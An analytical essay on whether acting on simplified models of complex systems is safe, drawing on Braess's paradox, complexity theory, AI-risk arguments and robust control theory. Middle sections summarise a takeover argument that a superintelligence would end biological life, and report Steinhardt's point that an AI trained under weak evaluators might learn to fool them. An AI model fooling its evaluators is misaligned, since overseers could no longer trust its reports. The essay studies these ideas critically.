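# Are simplified models of complex systems safe to act on?

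## What simplified models leave out, and what the claim says

A simplified model is a description of a system that leaves out some of its parts, interactions or detail so that people can understand it or compute with it. Examples include a city road map, the equations behind a weather forecast, the growth rate in a government budget, and the benchmark score that stands for what a new AI system can do. People constantly act on such models and have little choice about it. Every usable model falls between two absurd extremes that the physicist Gell-Mann (2001) describes in *Simplicity and Complexity*: a model that reproduces the entire system, and a model of the Earth so vague that it would fit any planet.

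The dispute is about the consequences of acting on simplified models of complex systems. Some complexity theorists and writers on AI safety hold that these models are useful, but that acting on them is certain to produce effects nobody foresaw. Others answer that rough models are safe as long as someone watches the results and leaves a margin for error, that simple models are safer than detailed ones, or that a richer model would solve the problem. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because writers use "useful", "complex" and "safe" to mean different things.

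### Box's remark and the uses of a model

The best-known sentence on the subject is the statistician George Box's "all models are wrong, but some are useful". In SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), Rick Wicklin traces the first half to a 1976 paper and the whole sentence to a 1978 conference talk, well before the 1987 textbook that most people cite. Box meant it as advice to working scientists. In *Aspects of scientific method* (1976), he points out that straight lines don't exist in nature, yet a statistician who assumes one can often get results close enough to use. Since no amount of elaboration will produce a correct model, he argues, scientists should look for a simple one and worry only about what is "importantly wrong".

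The remark doesn't provide a way to tell serious errors from minor ones before acting on a model. Box recommended trying the model, looking for discrepancies between theory and practice, and revising it. On this view, we learn that a technique is useful only by using it. That is sound advice for a statistician who can run another experiment next week, but less help to a government about to build a motorway. A model can also serve one purpose well and another badly. *Building Statistical Models* (Grogan-Kaylor, 2024) quotes the statistician David Hand, who lists several purposes, including understanding, predicting and choosing an action. For questions of safety, it helps to consider prediction and action separately, and to add a third purpose, using a model as a target.

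Forecasting a system usually doesn't change it. Counts of cars on past Tuesdays can predict next Tuesday's traffic fairly well, even if the forecaster doesn't know why people are driving. A failed forecast is only a wrong number, and the error is visible that Tuesday. But a forecast can change the system if people respond to it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers respond to the predictions, prices move, and the new prices go into the next round of predictions.

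Choosing an action requires more from a model, because the planner needs to know what would happen if something were different, while all the data come from the system as it was. The planner's change can itself break a regularity that held for years. Success can also be hard to define. An LSE blog post on model-driven policy contrasts throwing a ball through a hoop, where the ball goes in or does not, with decisions about lockdowns, where no model can integrate all the political, economic and social trade-offs.

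A model can also become the goal, when someone takes a measurable quantity as a stand-in, or proxy, for what they really want and then maximises it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a survey of research problems in machine learning, describes platforms that maximised clickthrough rates as an approximation to users' enjoyment, and unintentionally addicted many users and lowered their wellbeing. Clicks may have tracked enjoyment reasonably well while nobody was trying to maximise them. Because the optimising itself causes the damage, a model that passed every test as a predictor can still fail when it is used as a target.

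### Complex and merely complicated systems

The usual definition of a complex system comes from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon 1962) defines it as, roughly, a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction will find it "not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole". Insect colonies, cities and financial markets are standard examples. The inference is hard mainly because of three features of these systems.

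Feedback is a loop in which a system's output influences its own later behaviour, as with the house prices above. Nonlinearity means that effects are out of proportion to their causes. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes small disturbances that cascade through a system and large interventions that have almost no effect. Emergence occurs when the whole behaves in ways that are hard to reduce to the behaviour of its parts. Steinhardt (2023), in *Complex Systems are Hard to Control*, gives the example of an ant colony, which finds food and defends itself although each ant follows simple rules. Kolt and colleagues see something similar in language models. Simple formulas describe how the average training error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but they do not predict which particular abilities will appear, or when.

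Gell-Mann prefers a different test, under which a thing is complex if its regularities take a long time to describe. The United States tax code is complex in this sense, but a crystal is not, because its many ions are similar. Gell-Mann distinguishes this from being hard to calculate. The laws that set the energy levels of atomic nuclei are short, yet computers in 2001 could not work out their consequences. A modeller may therefore leave things out because there is too much to write down or too much to compute.

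Many authors also distinguish complex systems from complicated ones. The philosopher Paul Cilliers classed cars, jumbo jets and computers as complicated, because sufficiently clever people can work them out completely, and living organisms, language, society and the brain as complex, because nobody can. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* treats this as a difference in kind. Van der Merwe (2023), in *Collapsing the Complicated/Complex Distinction*, argues more convincingly that it is a difference of degree. The weather is clearly complex although it is not alive, and even a car rusts and wears in ways that depend on everything around it. Van der Merwe does keep a practical distinction, in which we may treat a system as complicated when doing so yields successful predictions or useful applications. Whether we may do so therefore depends on the task. Astronomers treat whole stars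 as elementary objects, and Simon observed that scientists who make this kind of simplification "usually get away with it", provided they are careful.

A commenter on Steinhardt's essay objected that "complex systems are hard to control" is partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand. The objection applies to any definition that equates complexity with unpredictability. It mostly doesn't apply to Simon's, which requires only that the inference not be trivial. A non-trivial inference can still succeed, as it does for traffic.

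### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's trip take longer. *Braess's Paradox* (Rathour, 2021) reproduces a version with round numbers from Easley and Kleinberg's textbook chapter *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (2012).

Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes from the same start to the same destination. One route begins with a narrow stretch that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and ends with a wide stretch that takes 45 minutes however many cars are on it. The other route has the same two kinds of stretch in the opposite order. If one route carried more cars, it would be slower and some drivers would switch, so they settle at 2,000 on each. Every trip then takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

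Now the city builds a link from the end of the first narrow stretch to the beginning of the second, so short that it takes practically no time to drive. The first driver to use it covers two narrow stretches at about 20 minutes each and arrives in about 40. Even with every car on it, a narrow stretch takes only 4,000/100 = 40 minutes, while a wide stretch always takes 45, so the narrow stretch is faster whatever the other drivers do. All 4,000 end up driving narrow, link, narrow, and the trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to an old route alone would need 40 + 45 = 85. If everyone ignored the link, the trip would take 65 minutes again, but no single driver can make that happen.

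The simplified model "more road, less delay" leaves out that drivers choose their routes and slow one another down. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), the English translation of the 1968 paper, starts from an older kind of traffic model in which each road has a fixed travel time, so an extra road can only help. Once travel times depend on the number of cars, a few lines of arithmetic show that an extra road can make every driver's trip longer. A planner who assumed fixed travel times would not foresee this, but one who let them vary with traffic would. Calling an effect unforeseen therefore means only that the people acting did not predict it, not that nobody could have.

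The same omission is also harmless much of the time. With 2,000 drivers on this network, the link cuts the trip from 55 minutes to 40. With 10,000, the narrow stretches take 50 minutes each, nobody uses the link, and the trip takes 95 minutes with or without it. The link lengthens the trip only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. Braess's original network has different travel times but shows the same pattern. The extra road raises the trip time from 83 to 92 at a flow of 6, and does no harm at flows of 2 and 20.

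Braess's model also leaves things out. It holds the number of cars fixed, ignores random variation, and assumes that drivers know the travel times. Steinhardt describes how a new highway can also worsen congestion by attracting new drivers, which a model with a fixed number of cars cannot show. Adding this effect to the model would still leave something else out.

### Three claims in one

The view that simplified models are useful but dangerous to act on contains three claims of quite different strength.

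The incompleteness claim is that every simplified model of a complex system leaves something out. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, call this inevitable for the models that AI agents act on, whether a person wrote the model or a machine learned it. The claim is close to a truism, given what "simplified" means. It differs from Box's claim that all models are wrong, which the statistician Mark van der Laan has called "complete nonsense". A letter in Amstat News' *In Response to ‘Statistics as a Science, Not an Art’* (2015) quotes and disputes van der Laan's verdict. Whoever is right about statistics, a model can be incomplete without being false. "The trip will take between 30 and 120 minutes" omits nearly everything about the traffic but is true in every case above with 4,000 drivers.

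The surprise claim is that acting on such a model will sooner or later have effects the model did not predict. It follows from the model's incompleteness only if the missing part bears on the action someone actually takes, and with 2,000 drivers it does not. "Sooner or later" also assumes that the chance of an unpredicted effect does not fall too quickly as people keep acting. If each action carries a 2 per cent chance of an unpredicted effect, the chance of at least one over 100 independent actions is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the actions continue. But if people learn and the chance halves after each action, the chance of ever having an unpredicted effect stays below 4 per cent. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the facts about the system and the people in it.

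Much of the published wording is more cautious than the surprise claim. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, Hendrycks (2024) writes that interventions in complex systems "often" have unintended side effects. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls the effects of such interventions difficult to predict. Steinhardt comes closer to the surprise claim, finding that straightforward attempts at control lead to unintended consequences in every system on a list ranging from traffic to culture.

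The harm claim is that some of the unpredicted effects will be serious and that nobody can keep them within safe limits. This claim also needs further support, because an unpredicted effect may be small, easy to undo, or welcome. When New York closed 42nd Street for a day in 1990, for example, congestion in the area went down. Kolt and colleagues give reasons to expect worse in some systems. A power cut can take down the internet, whose loss causes further power cuts, and with AI it may be too late to intervene by the time anyone properly understands what a system can do. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) applies the claim to regulation, arguing that the most consequential harms are often ones that no rule was aimed at and that arise as people adapt to the rules. These arguments depend on how fast harm develops and how far it spreads, so they may well hold for power grids or AI but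 not for a short link road, which the city can close again.

A model is safe to act on, in the useful sense, if the resulting harm stays within limits stated beforehand. If "safe" meant free of error, the incompleteness claim alone would settle the question, and nothing engineers have built would count as safe. Such limits can be set without foreseeing the particular harm. Braess's lecture slides, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, give a theorem that on roads whose travel times increase linearly with traffic, drivers who choose their own routes never take more than 4/3 as long as they would under the best possible central control. Since a controller could always leave a new road empty, adding one can lengthen the trip by at most a third. In the example above, the trip went from 65 minutes to 80, an increase of 23 per cent. Without knowing about the paradox or whether the link would help or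 hurt, a planner could still have relied on that limit, as long as the number of drivers stayed the same.

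## The view that unforeseen effects cannot be avoided

The limit on how much a new road can lengthen trips holds only while the number of drivers stays the same, and a planner cannot use the traffic model to check whether it will. Writers who think unforeseen effects are unavoidable base their argument on conditions like this one. They argue that every model leaves out something that affects what it includes, and that nobody can use the model itself to judge how much the missing part matters.

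### Incompressibility

Richardson, Cilliers and Lissack, in *Complexity Science* (2001), call complex systems incompressible, meaning that a model covering everything a system might do, now or later, would have to be at least as complex as the system itself. They reason that everything in a complex system connects to everything else, directly or through intermediaries, so wherever modellers draw the system's boundary, something outside it will at some time affect what happens inside. They think such boundaries reflect our need for a bounded description more than any break in nature. Strictly speaking, they say, there is only one complex system, and they suggest renaming their field the "science of partial complex systems".

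A complete model would also give little warning. Heylighen (1993), in *The Principle of Incomplete Knowledge*, points out that if trying things out took as long in the model as in the world, nobody could anticipate anything. The argument doesn't always hold, because a fast computer can simulate a slow process ahead of time, but nobody can simulate a whole city ahead of time in every detail. A more elaborate model also still has a limit to what it includes. Richardson, in *On the Limits of Bottom-Up Computer Simulation*, questions the assumption that detailed simulations must suit complex systems better than simple linear models just because the simulations are more complex themselves.

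So far this supports only the claim that models are incomplete. An incomplete model would still be safe to act on if modellers could be sure they had left out only unimportant factors, but Cilliers denies that they can be. In *What Can We Learn From a Theory of Complexity?* (2000), he argues that we have to select from the possible factors, but when they interact nonlinearly "we will never know" whether something we dropped as insignificant in fact mattered. He warns that a casual remark or a tone of voice may change everything in an organisation, while a grand five-year plan may turn out to have been meaningless.

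Braess's roads show why nonlinearity matters. The link road shortens trips when there are 2,000 drivers but lengthens them when there are 4,000. If effects simply added up, a factor that added one minute to a trip would add one minute at any level of traffic, and a modeller could measure it once and decide to ignore it. A planner who had tested a model with fixed travel times on a quiet network would have found no problem.

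Studying the missing part on its own doesn't answer the question either. In *Rules and Complex Systems* (2000), Cilliers argues that the important characteristics of a complex system depend on the relationships between its parts, so taking the system apart destroys those characteristics.

In *Why We Cannot Know Complex Things Completely* (2002), Cilliers distinguishes boundaries from limits. We can look at both sides of a boundary, such as a national border, but only one side of a limit. Better methods can move the limits of our understanding, but there will always be some, and "we cannot calculate what it is that escapes our grasp". If he is right, an error estimate doesn't solve the problem, because it covers only the uncertainties the modeller thought of. Even a computer model as complex as the system it represents would not give us complete knowledge, because people would simplify it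 when they interpreted it. Cilliers uses the word "ethics" for how we cope with what we cannot calculate.

### What Richardson and Cilliers concede

Cilliers and Richardson still accept modelling and planning despite these limits. Cilliers calls his point about small causes "not an argument against proper planning", and says that computational models are doing wonderful things. Richardson and colleagues consider a sceptical reading of their own argument, in which a slightly misplaced boundary could make a model wholly unsuitable for the decision it supports. They reject this reading as a guide to analysis because people cannot think without categories, but they keep it as a "health warning".

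They also say that an approximate model's lessons carry over to new conditions that are qualitatively like those the modeller assumed. They explain this using basins of attraction. A system that starts anywhere within one basin settles into the same pattern of behaviour, just as rain that falls anywhere on one side of a watershed ends up in the same river. If conditions move into a different basin, the lessons may no longer apply. Somebody has to judge whether the new conditions are sufficiently alike, and overlooking a small feature could make that judgement wrong.

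With this concession, the claim that surprises are unavoidable becomes conditional. A rough model can keep working for years inside the basin, and how often people leave the basin without noticing is a factual question about particular systems. In Braess's road network, the boundaries are at 3,000 and 9,000 drivers, and anyone with the right model can calculate them. For cases where nobody can do the calculation, Richardson and colleagues advise analysts to compare several perspectives, including formal models and personal experience, so that each exposes gaps in the others. People then have to act as if the winning perspective were true, while staying ready to redraw its boundaries.

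Cilliers's critics doubt that incompressibility is simply a fact about a system. In a review of Cilliers's 1998 book *Complexity and Postmodernism*, Spurrett (1999) describes an old laptop running a simulated neural network. By Cilliers's definitions, the laptop is merely complicated and the network is complex, so the same object falls into both classes, depending on the level of description. The philosopher Lee McIntyre, whom Cilliers quotes, holds that a new description could always reveal simpler regularities. Cilliers answers that this view treats descriptions as mere instruments and has trouble avoiding relativism. That may be a fair objection to McIntyre's philosophy of science, but it doesn't rule out such a description of the traffic or economy a planner cares about.

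Spurrett also questions why Cilliers sets chaos theory aside. Cilliers argued that complex systems are robust, able to "perform in the same way under different conditions", so sensitivity to tiny differences matters little. Spurrett objects that researchers who study chaos also investigate stability, such as the long life of Jupiter's Red Spot. Robustness is also a problem for Cilliers's view of whether simplified models are safe, because a system that performs the same way under different conditions will be unaffected by many of the things a modeller leaves out. Cilliers can still hold that we never know beforehand which omissions matter, but he can't hold that most of them do.

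In *On Paul Cilliers’ Approach to Complexity*, Van Der Merwe (2021) finds a dilemma in Cilliers' view that every model of a complex system is provisional and tied to a context, but that neural networks model such systems better than explicit rules do. A neural network is also a simplification, so if simplifying always loses something vital, neural networks lose it too. If some simplifications lose less than others, we can rank them, but incompressibility alone doesn't tell us which are good enough. Cilliers might reply that neural networks are only the best choice by present standards, but Van Der Merwe thinks this would give quantum theory and astrology equal standing. A planner can avoid the dilemma more modestly by ranking models by how well they predict under the conditions at hand.

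### The argument about superintelligent AI

Forrest Landry, Will Petillo and Remmelt Ellen apply a similar line of thought to AI and reach a far harsher conclusion. Their subject is a superintelligence, an AI powerful enough to shape world events and maintain itself. Much research on AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals compatible with human ones, assumes that a superintelligence with good goals would bring about good results. They doubt that it could control its side-effects, or even keep its goals. They call the theory "substrate needs convergence", after the physical conditions that machines need because of the material they consist of. Petillo lays it out in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), without taking a position on whether it is true. In shortened form:

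1. No system, not even a superintelligence, can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its environment.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even the superintelligence cannot foresee.
3. Among these effects, some of its new subsystems will come to act in more growth-oriented ways than it intended.
4. Evolutionary selection favours such subsystems over those that serve the original goals.
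5. Preserving the original goals against this selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, the parts that best serve their own needs replace the rest.
7. The physical needs of silicon machines and of living things are incompatible.
8. Self-sustaining machines will have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. A superintelligence will therefore destroy all biological life in the long run, as a side-effect, whatever goals its makers gave it.

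The first two steps apply the incompleteness and surprise claims to the most capable agent imaginable. Its sensors take in only part of the world, noise affects both its sensors and its actions, and its simulations have to be simplified. In the theory, control means detecting conditions, modelling them, simulating an action's effects, comparing the result with the goal, and correcting the difference. Some effects are missed at each of these five stages, and the losses compound. If, for illustration, each stage handled 99 per cent of the effects that matter, the whole loop would handle 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent.

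Better modelling would raise that figure. But in the discussion below Petillo's post, a defender of the theory argues that modelling the relevant aspects of the world well doesn't solve the separate problem of knowing which aspects are relevant. The defender gives the example of a Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight, after the loss of two Max aircraft should already have made everyone more careful. Perhaps one worker looked at a text message and forgot the bolts, the defender suggests, and another never inspected them after a bad conversation with a girlfriend that morning. Even an accurate model of the aircraft would not include that conversation. Adding a second control system to watch the first doesn't help if both rest on the same idea of what is relevant. This argument is close to Cilliers's argument about omissions, and it is the most persuasive part of the theory.

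Small unforeseen effects might be tolerable if they tended to cancel out, but Petillo gives two reasons to expect them to accumulate. One is that the world may magnify errors. The ideal gas law accurately predicts the pressure of a gas, even though the atoms move chaotically, because their movements average out. But in a model of three bodies orbiting one another in space, small inaccuracies grow exponentially. Defenders of the theory think the world a superintelligence would have to manage is more like the three bodies than the gas.

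The other reason is selection. Components that happen to behave in ways that keep them running or get them copied will outlast those whose quirks harm them, so changes that favour growth build up without anyone intending it. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* compares this with cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but some resist and kill the host. Petillo leaves open whether a superintelligence would control its parts better than the immune system does, treating that as a question about how likely the theory is rather than whether it is plausible.

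### Bounded chaos and errors that cancel

Readers of the post soon agreed that the crux was the fifth premise, that preserving the goals takes more control than any system can have. One accepted that some error is nearly inevitable but saw no reason why small errors must compound until the whole system fails. This reader argued that people already run some systems with very low failure rates. They can work well within their abilities and devote extra resources to backups, so that errors cancel out, and a superintelligence should find this easier than we do.

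Another reader replied to the comparison with chaotic systems that chaos has bounds. Nobody can forecast New York's weather a month ahead, but we can be almost certain that it won't include five hundred simultaneous tornadoes, and builders know how to make structures that withstand nearly any weather for a very long time. The example shows that effects can be unforeseen without doing harm, since a well-made building can stand through weather that nobody predicted.

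The theory's defenders answer that a superintelligence differs from a building or an aircraft in scale. Engineers who prevent jet crashes understand their domain, choose a goal and reduce deviations from it. They put much less effort into controlling how jet travel changes society, or how those changes affect the design of later jets, for example through military demand. The plough increased food production, and it also helped bring about dense populations, concentrated wealth and large-scale warfare. Anyone trying to foresee such social effects would need a model of the entire world, including the modeller.

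Defenders of this view also argue that backups work well in aviation, where the software doesn't constantly change, but that a learning system keeps altering what the backups are meant to protect. Experience reduces the number of relevant unknowns in ordinary engineering, but the defenders don't expect it to do so for a machine that keeps learning in new environments.

One critic proposed a hundred layers of defence, each reporting faults in the others, so that selection would have to get past all of them at once. If each layer had a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all hundred failing would be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. But if there were a 1 per cent chance that every layer had the same blind spot, the risk would be at least 1 per cent however many layers the designers added. Neither side offers evidence about whether the layers would share blind spots.

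A defender of the theory summarized it in the formula y = xᵃ − xᵇ, where x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, which is positive if the effect is good. The exponent a is the rate at which control grows as capability rises, and b is the rate at which the things that need to be controlled grow. If b is larger than a, y is positive only when x is below 1. The defender suggests that an AI that weak could not do anything important, such as prevent others from building a dangerous AI.

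The figure of 1, however, results from leaving constants out of the formula. If y = cxᵃ − dxᵇ, the effect stays positive until x reaches c/d raised to the power 1/(b − a). If c is a thousand times d and b exceeds a by 1, the crossover comes at 1,000. So even if complexity outgrows control, the formula implies only that a ceiling exists, not that it is low. The defender gives no measurements of a or b, and admits to being unsure what a proof would look like. The argument also relies on a very simple model, which is odd in a case against simplified models.

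Critics also argued that people already face disasters they cannot foresee, and with worse models than a superintelligence would have, so the question is whether building one would make things worse overall. Defenders reply that people depend on the living world and have reason to pull back when they damage it, whereas machines made of other materials would not. This argument may be sound, but it is about incentives, and the limits of modelling don't support it.

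The writings on the theory differ in how strongly they state it. Petillo aims only to show that the theory is plausible and leaves a proof of the fifth premise outside the post's scope. A reader who requested a link to the proof was asked to be patient with an unfamiliar and complicated argument. Landry also appeals to a mathematical result about what one program can determine about another, apparently Rice's theorem, but how far that result applies is a separate question. Yet *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to the series of posts, says that according to the theory, a self-sufficient AI compatible with biological life is "impossible in principle", and the only way to be safe is not to build one.

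The theory has two conclusions. The weaker is that nobody can soundly guarantee that the chance of human extinction will stay below a stated percentage. The stronger is that this chance approaches certainty over the long term. Gaps in what anyone can model, and doubts about which factors are relevant, lend some support to the weaker conclusion, and a cautious person might think it reason enough not to build such a machine. The stronger conclusion depends on the premise about control, which the three writers have so far supported only with analogies and intuitions.

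### Hard to control rather than impossible

Steinhardt makes a milder case in a 2023 essay on complex adaptive systems, whose parts adjust to their surroundings and change together over time. Steinhardt argues that engineers' usual methods, which are reliable components, separate modules and spare capacity, work less well in these systems. A government can test its public messages thoroughly and still provoke a backlash. The United States divided power among branches of government, but over time the branches extended their powers beyond their original scope. Duplicate routes make a road network hard to influence, because closing one street may only move the cars to the next.

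The essay's examples include both unexpected effects and systems that resist change. Park managers who bring in a predator to reduce an invasive species may not expect it to eat native animals as well. During parts of the pandemic, by contrast, people became less cautious when case counts were low and more cautious when they were high, which kept the average number of people each patient infected close to one and made many policies surprisingly ineffective. A system that keeps returning to the same value is hard to change, but it is fairly predictable once someone has noticed the feedback, which can also limit the damage from a bad policy.

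The commenter who called the essay's thesis partly circular also objected that most of its examples describe a single attempt at control, although feedback from one attempt can guide the next. A city that builds a highway and sees it fill with traffic, for example, can learn from the result. The commenter also noted that Steinhardt doesn't ask whether American government would have gone worse without its separate branches. Both points are fair. Steinhardt credits GPT-4 with producing the examples, and a list of cases picked to illustrate failure cannot show how often attempts at control fail. But a second attempt is of limited use when people cannot undo the first. A park, for example, may be unable to remove a predator that has started to breed.

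Steinhardt assumes that some control is possible, and recommends not rewarding small steps towards bad behaviour. Low doses of antibiotics let some bacteria survive and develop resistance, and an AI system first trained under error-prone evaluators might similarly learn to fool them, then get better at it as the evaluators improve. Steinhardt also recommends training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, using a greater variety of models so that one can check another, and not building some systems. When the essay appeared, Steinhardt considered resistance to change and emergent goals not yet common in neural networks, but expected them to become so.

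Kolt and colleagues likewise treat unpredictability as something to govern. They cite a failed forecast by the mathematician Terence Tao, who expected that AI would be unable to solve the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved more than 25 per cent of them, where earlier models had solved 2 per cent. They also worry that failures will occur together, because many products rely on the same underlying model and a fault in it can appear in all of them. Some systems that produce insecure code, for instance, also tend to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

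For this reason they criticise the European Union's AI Act, which defines systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects and so leaves out the ones nobody foresaw. They want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, and to revise rules as information comes in. The drawback is that regulators acting early have little information. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good before the disease has spread, when people still know little about it.

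Kolt and colleagues also expect less severe risks from AI systems that work in closed settings with few outside links. If regulators can keep a system isolated, less of what the model leaves out can affect it. They then don't have to identify every outside influence beforehand, even if Cilliers is right about omissions.

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Hugo Roger Paz makes a stronger theoretical claim but gives similar practical advice. Paz argues that refining risk categories cannot fix the basic mistake of treating harm as a property of a particular AI system, and recommends using causal models and simulations to explore what a rule might do before a government adopts it. These are simplified models too, but Paz values them for revealing possible side effects, not for prediction. That defence is reasonable, though it also means that the number of unforeseen effects depends partly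 on how hard people look.

### Which claims the authors argue for

Only Landry, Petillo and Ellen's theory includes the full harm claim, and its key premise is the one they have not established. The other authors either do not make this claim or treat serious harm as a risk.

| Author | Incompleteness claim | Surprise claim | Harm claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cilliers | Argued | Argued in a weaker form: we can never rule surprises out | Not made |
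| Richardson and colleagues | Argued | Argued for conditions that differ in kind from those the model assumes | Not made |
| Landry, Petillo and Ellen | Argued | Argued for a superintelligence that changes itself | Asserted, because it rests on the unproved premise about control |
| Steinhardt | Taken for granted | Argued from examples | Argued as a risk, not a certainty |
| Kolt and colleagues | Taken for granted | Argued for AI, from its feedback loops and sudden new abilities | Argued as a possibility |
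| Paz | Argued | Argued from general features of complex systems | Asserted as frequent, not certain |

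## The view that rough models are safe with feedback and margins

Control engineers, who design autopilots, thermostats and the regulators in power stations, agree with Cilliers that they cannot know everything their models leave out, and they expect surprises. But they think a rough model is safe to act on if they can bound its error, keep measuring the real system, and correct their actions as the measurements come in. They therefore accept the incompleteness claim but dispute the harm claim, and for some systems they can prove that acting on a rough model is safe.

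### How feedback makes up for a poor model

Suppose an engineer wants to warm a room by 10 degrees, using a model in which each unit of heater power adds 1 degree. The engineer sets the power to 10 and doesn't adjust it. If an open window means that each unit adds only 0.8 degrees, the room warms by 8 degrees, 20 per cent too little. Now suppose a controller measures the temperature and sets the power to 50 times the shortfall in degrees. If the model is right, the room warms by 10 × 50/51 = 9.80 degrees. With the window open, it warms by 10 × 40/41 = 9.76 degrees. The same error in the model now changes the result by only about half a per cent, and the controller needs no information about the window.

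Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, give this as a very important reason for using feedback, because engineers' models "are almost never perfect". But a controller that reacts so strongly can do damage. If its thermometer responds late, it keeps heating after the room is warm enough, then overcorrects in the other direction, and the swings may grow. Engineers call a loop with growing swings unstable. They need to know how strongly a controller can react before errors in its model make the loop unstable.

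To find out, they treat any disturbance as a mixture of oscillations at different frequencies. They write a frequency as ω and measure it in radians per second, with 2π radians to a full cycle. T(jω) describes how closely the controlled system would follow an oscillation at that frequency if the model were right. A size of 1 means that it follows the oscillation fully, and a size near 0 means that it hardly responds. (The j is the square root of −1, which lets one number record both the size and the timing of an oscillation.) Δ(jω) is the relative error of the model, so a size of 0.2 means that the real response differs from the modelled one by 20 per cent. The loop is certain to be stable if

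|T(jω)| · |Δ(jω)| < 1 at every frequency ω.

In the proof, P₀ is the model, K is the controller, and P₀(1 + Δ) is the real system, where Δ is the model's relative error. As the error grows from zero, the loop can become unstable only by passing through a point where it sustains an oscillation with no outside push, which requires 1 + P₀(1 + Δ)K = 0 at some frequency. Since T = P₀K/(1 + P₀K), the left side equals (1 + P₀K)(1 + TΔ). The first factor is never zero, because the engineer chose a controller that stabilizes the model. The second cannot be zero while |TΔ| < 1. Under that condition, the effect of the model's error shrinks each time it travels round the loop, so errors need not accumulate as defenders of the theory about superintelligent AI expect.

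To use the condition, an engineer needs only an upper limit on the size of Δ at each frequency. Dahleh and colleagues point out that the systems within such a limit include some "of arbitrarily large order", meaning that they can have any number of internal variables. A guarantee based on a simple model can therefore cover systems far more complicated than the model. The engineer doesn't need to know which omitted factor matters, as long as all the omitted factors together stay within the limit, so the guarantee can hold even if Cilliers is right that we never know which one matters.

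The guarantee holds only if the real system stays within the limit and the model includes any tendency of the system to run away when nobody controls it. The condition is cautious because it allows for the worst error within the limit. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* notes that the theorem behind it does not use any special structure in the errors, so a loop can fail to meet the condition and still be stable.

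### A tank with a slow gauge

The water level in a tank depends on total inflow minus total outflow, so engineers call the tank an integrator. Suppose a controller sets the net inflow to K times the shortfall in the level. In the model, the gauge shows the level instantly, so the shortfall shrinks in proportion to e^(−Kt), where t is the time in seconds. Any positive K is then stable, and a larger K is always better. The real gauge's reading can be up to 0.5 seconds old.

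For this tank, |T(jω)| = K/√(ω² + K²). A delay of τ seconds shifts the timing of an oscillation without changing its size, which gives a relative error of |e^(−jωτ) − 1|. This is never more than ωτ, and so never more than 0.5ω. Multiplying the two gives

|T(jω)| · |Δ(jω)| ≤ 0.5ωK/√(ω² + K²) < 0.5K.

The condition therefore guarantees stability for any K up to 2.

The exact limit on K is higher, at about 3.14. Dawson explains in *Time Delays* that an integrator makes an oscillation lag by a quarter of a cycle, and that a delay adds more lag without making the oscillation any smaller. Once the total lag reaches half a cycle, each correction feeds the oscillation it should remove. With a half-second delay, this happens at ω = π/(2 · 0.5), or about 3.14 radians per second. The tank multiplies an oscillation at that frequency by K/ω, so the oscillation dies out if K is below 3.14 and grows if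 K is above it. Most of the gap between 2 and 3.14 comes from rounding the delay error up to 0.5ω. With the exact error, the condition that gave 2 allows K up to about 2.95.

A stronger correction works faster but tolerates less delay:

| Gain K | Time for the shortfall to shrink to 37%, according to the model | Delay at which the real loop stops being stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 seconds | 3.14 seconds |
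| 1 | 1 second | 1.57 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 seconds | 0.79 seconds |
| 4 | 0.25 seconds | 0.39 seconds |

If the gauge were a full second late, the controller with K = 2 would make the level swing more and more widely. The error would be in the assumed limit of 0.5 seconds on the delay, not in the calculation. K = 1 would still be safe. Dawson advises leaving the delay alone and making the loop slow enough that the delay matters little. In one example Dawson keeps an eighth of a cycle in reserve, which for this tank would mean a K of about 1.57. Fishery managers who cut catches only after a stock has shrunk have the same problem, with delays of years.

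Some feedback systems have no margin for delay. *Conditions for Robustness and Nonrobustness of the Stability of Feedback Systems* (Logemann, Rebarber and Weiss, 1996) examines loops that are stable when modeled without delay but become unstable with any delay, however short. A faster sensor would not fix such a design, because it would still add some delay.

### What margins cost

Dahleh and colleagues describe a motor that moves the tip of a beam. Their model treats the beam as rigid, and their first controller puts the tip in place within a fraction of a second. The real beam bends, and with the same controller it becomes unstable. Checking the robust-stability condition would have shown the risk, since it fails for frequencies between 3 and 70 radians per second. They then treated the bending as error in the rigid model, rather than adding it to the model, and designed a controller too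 slow to excite it. This controller also keeps the beam stable if it bends in other ways they haven't modelled, as long as those stay within the same error limit. But it is a thousand times slower than the first. By the robust-stability condition, a controller only a hundred times slower would also have been safe, so they gave up more speed than this beam required.

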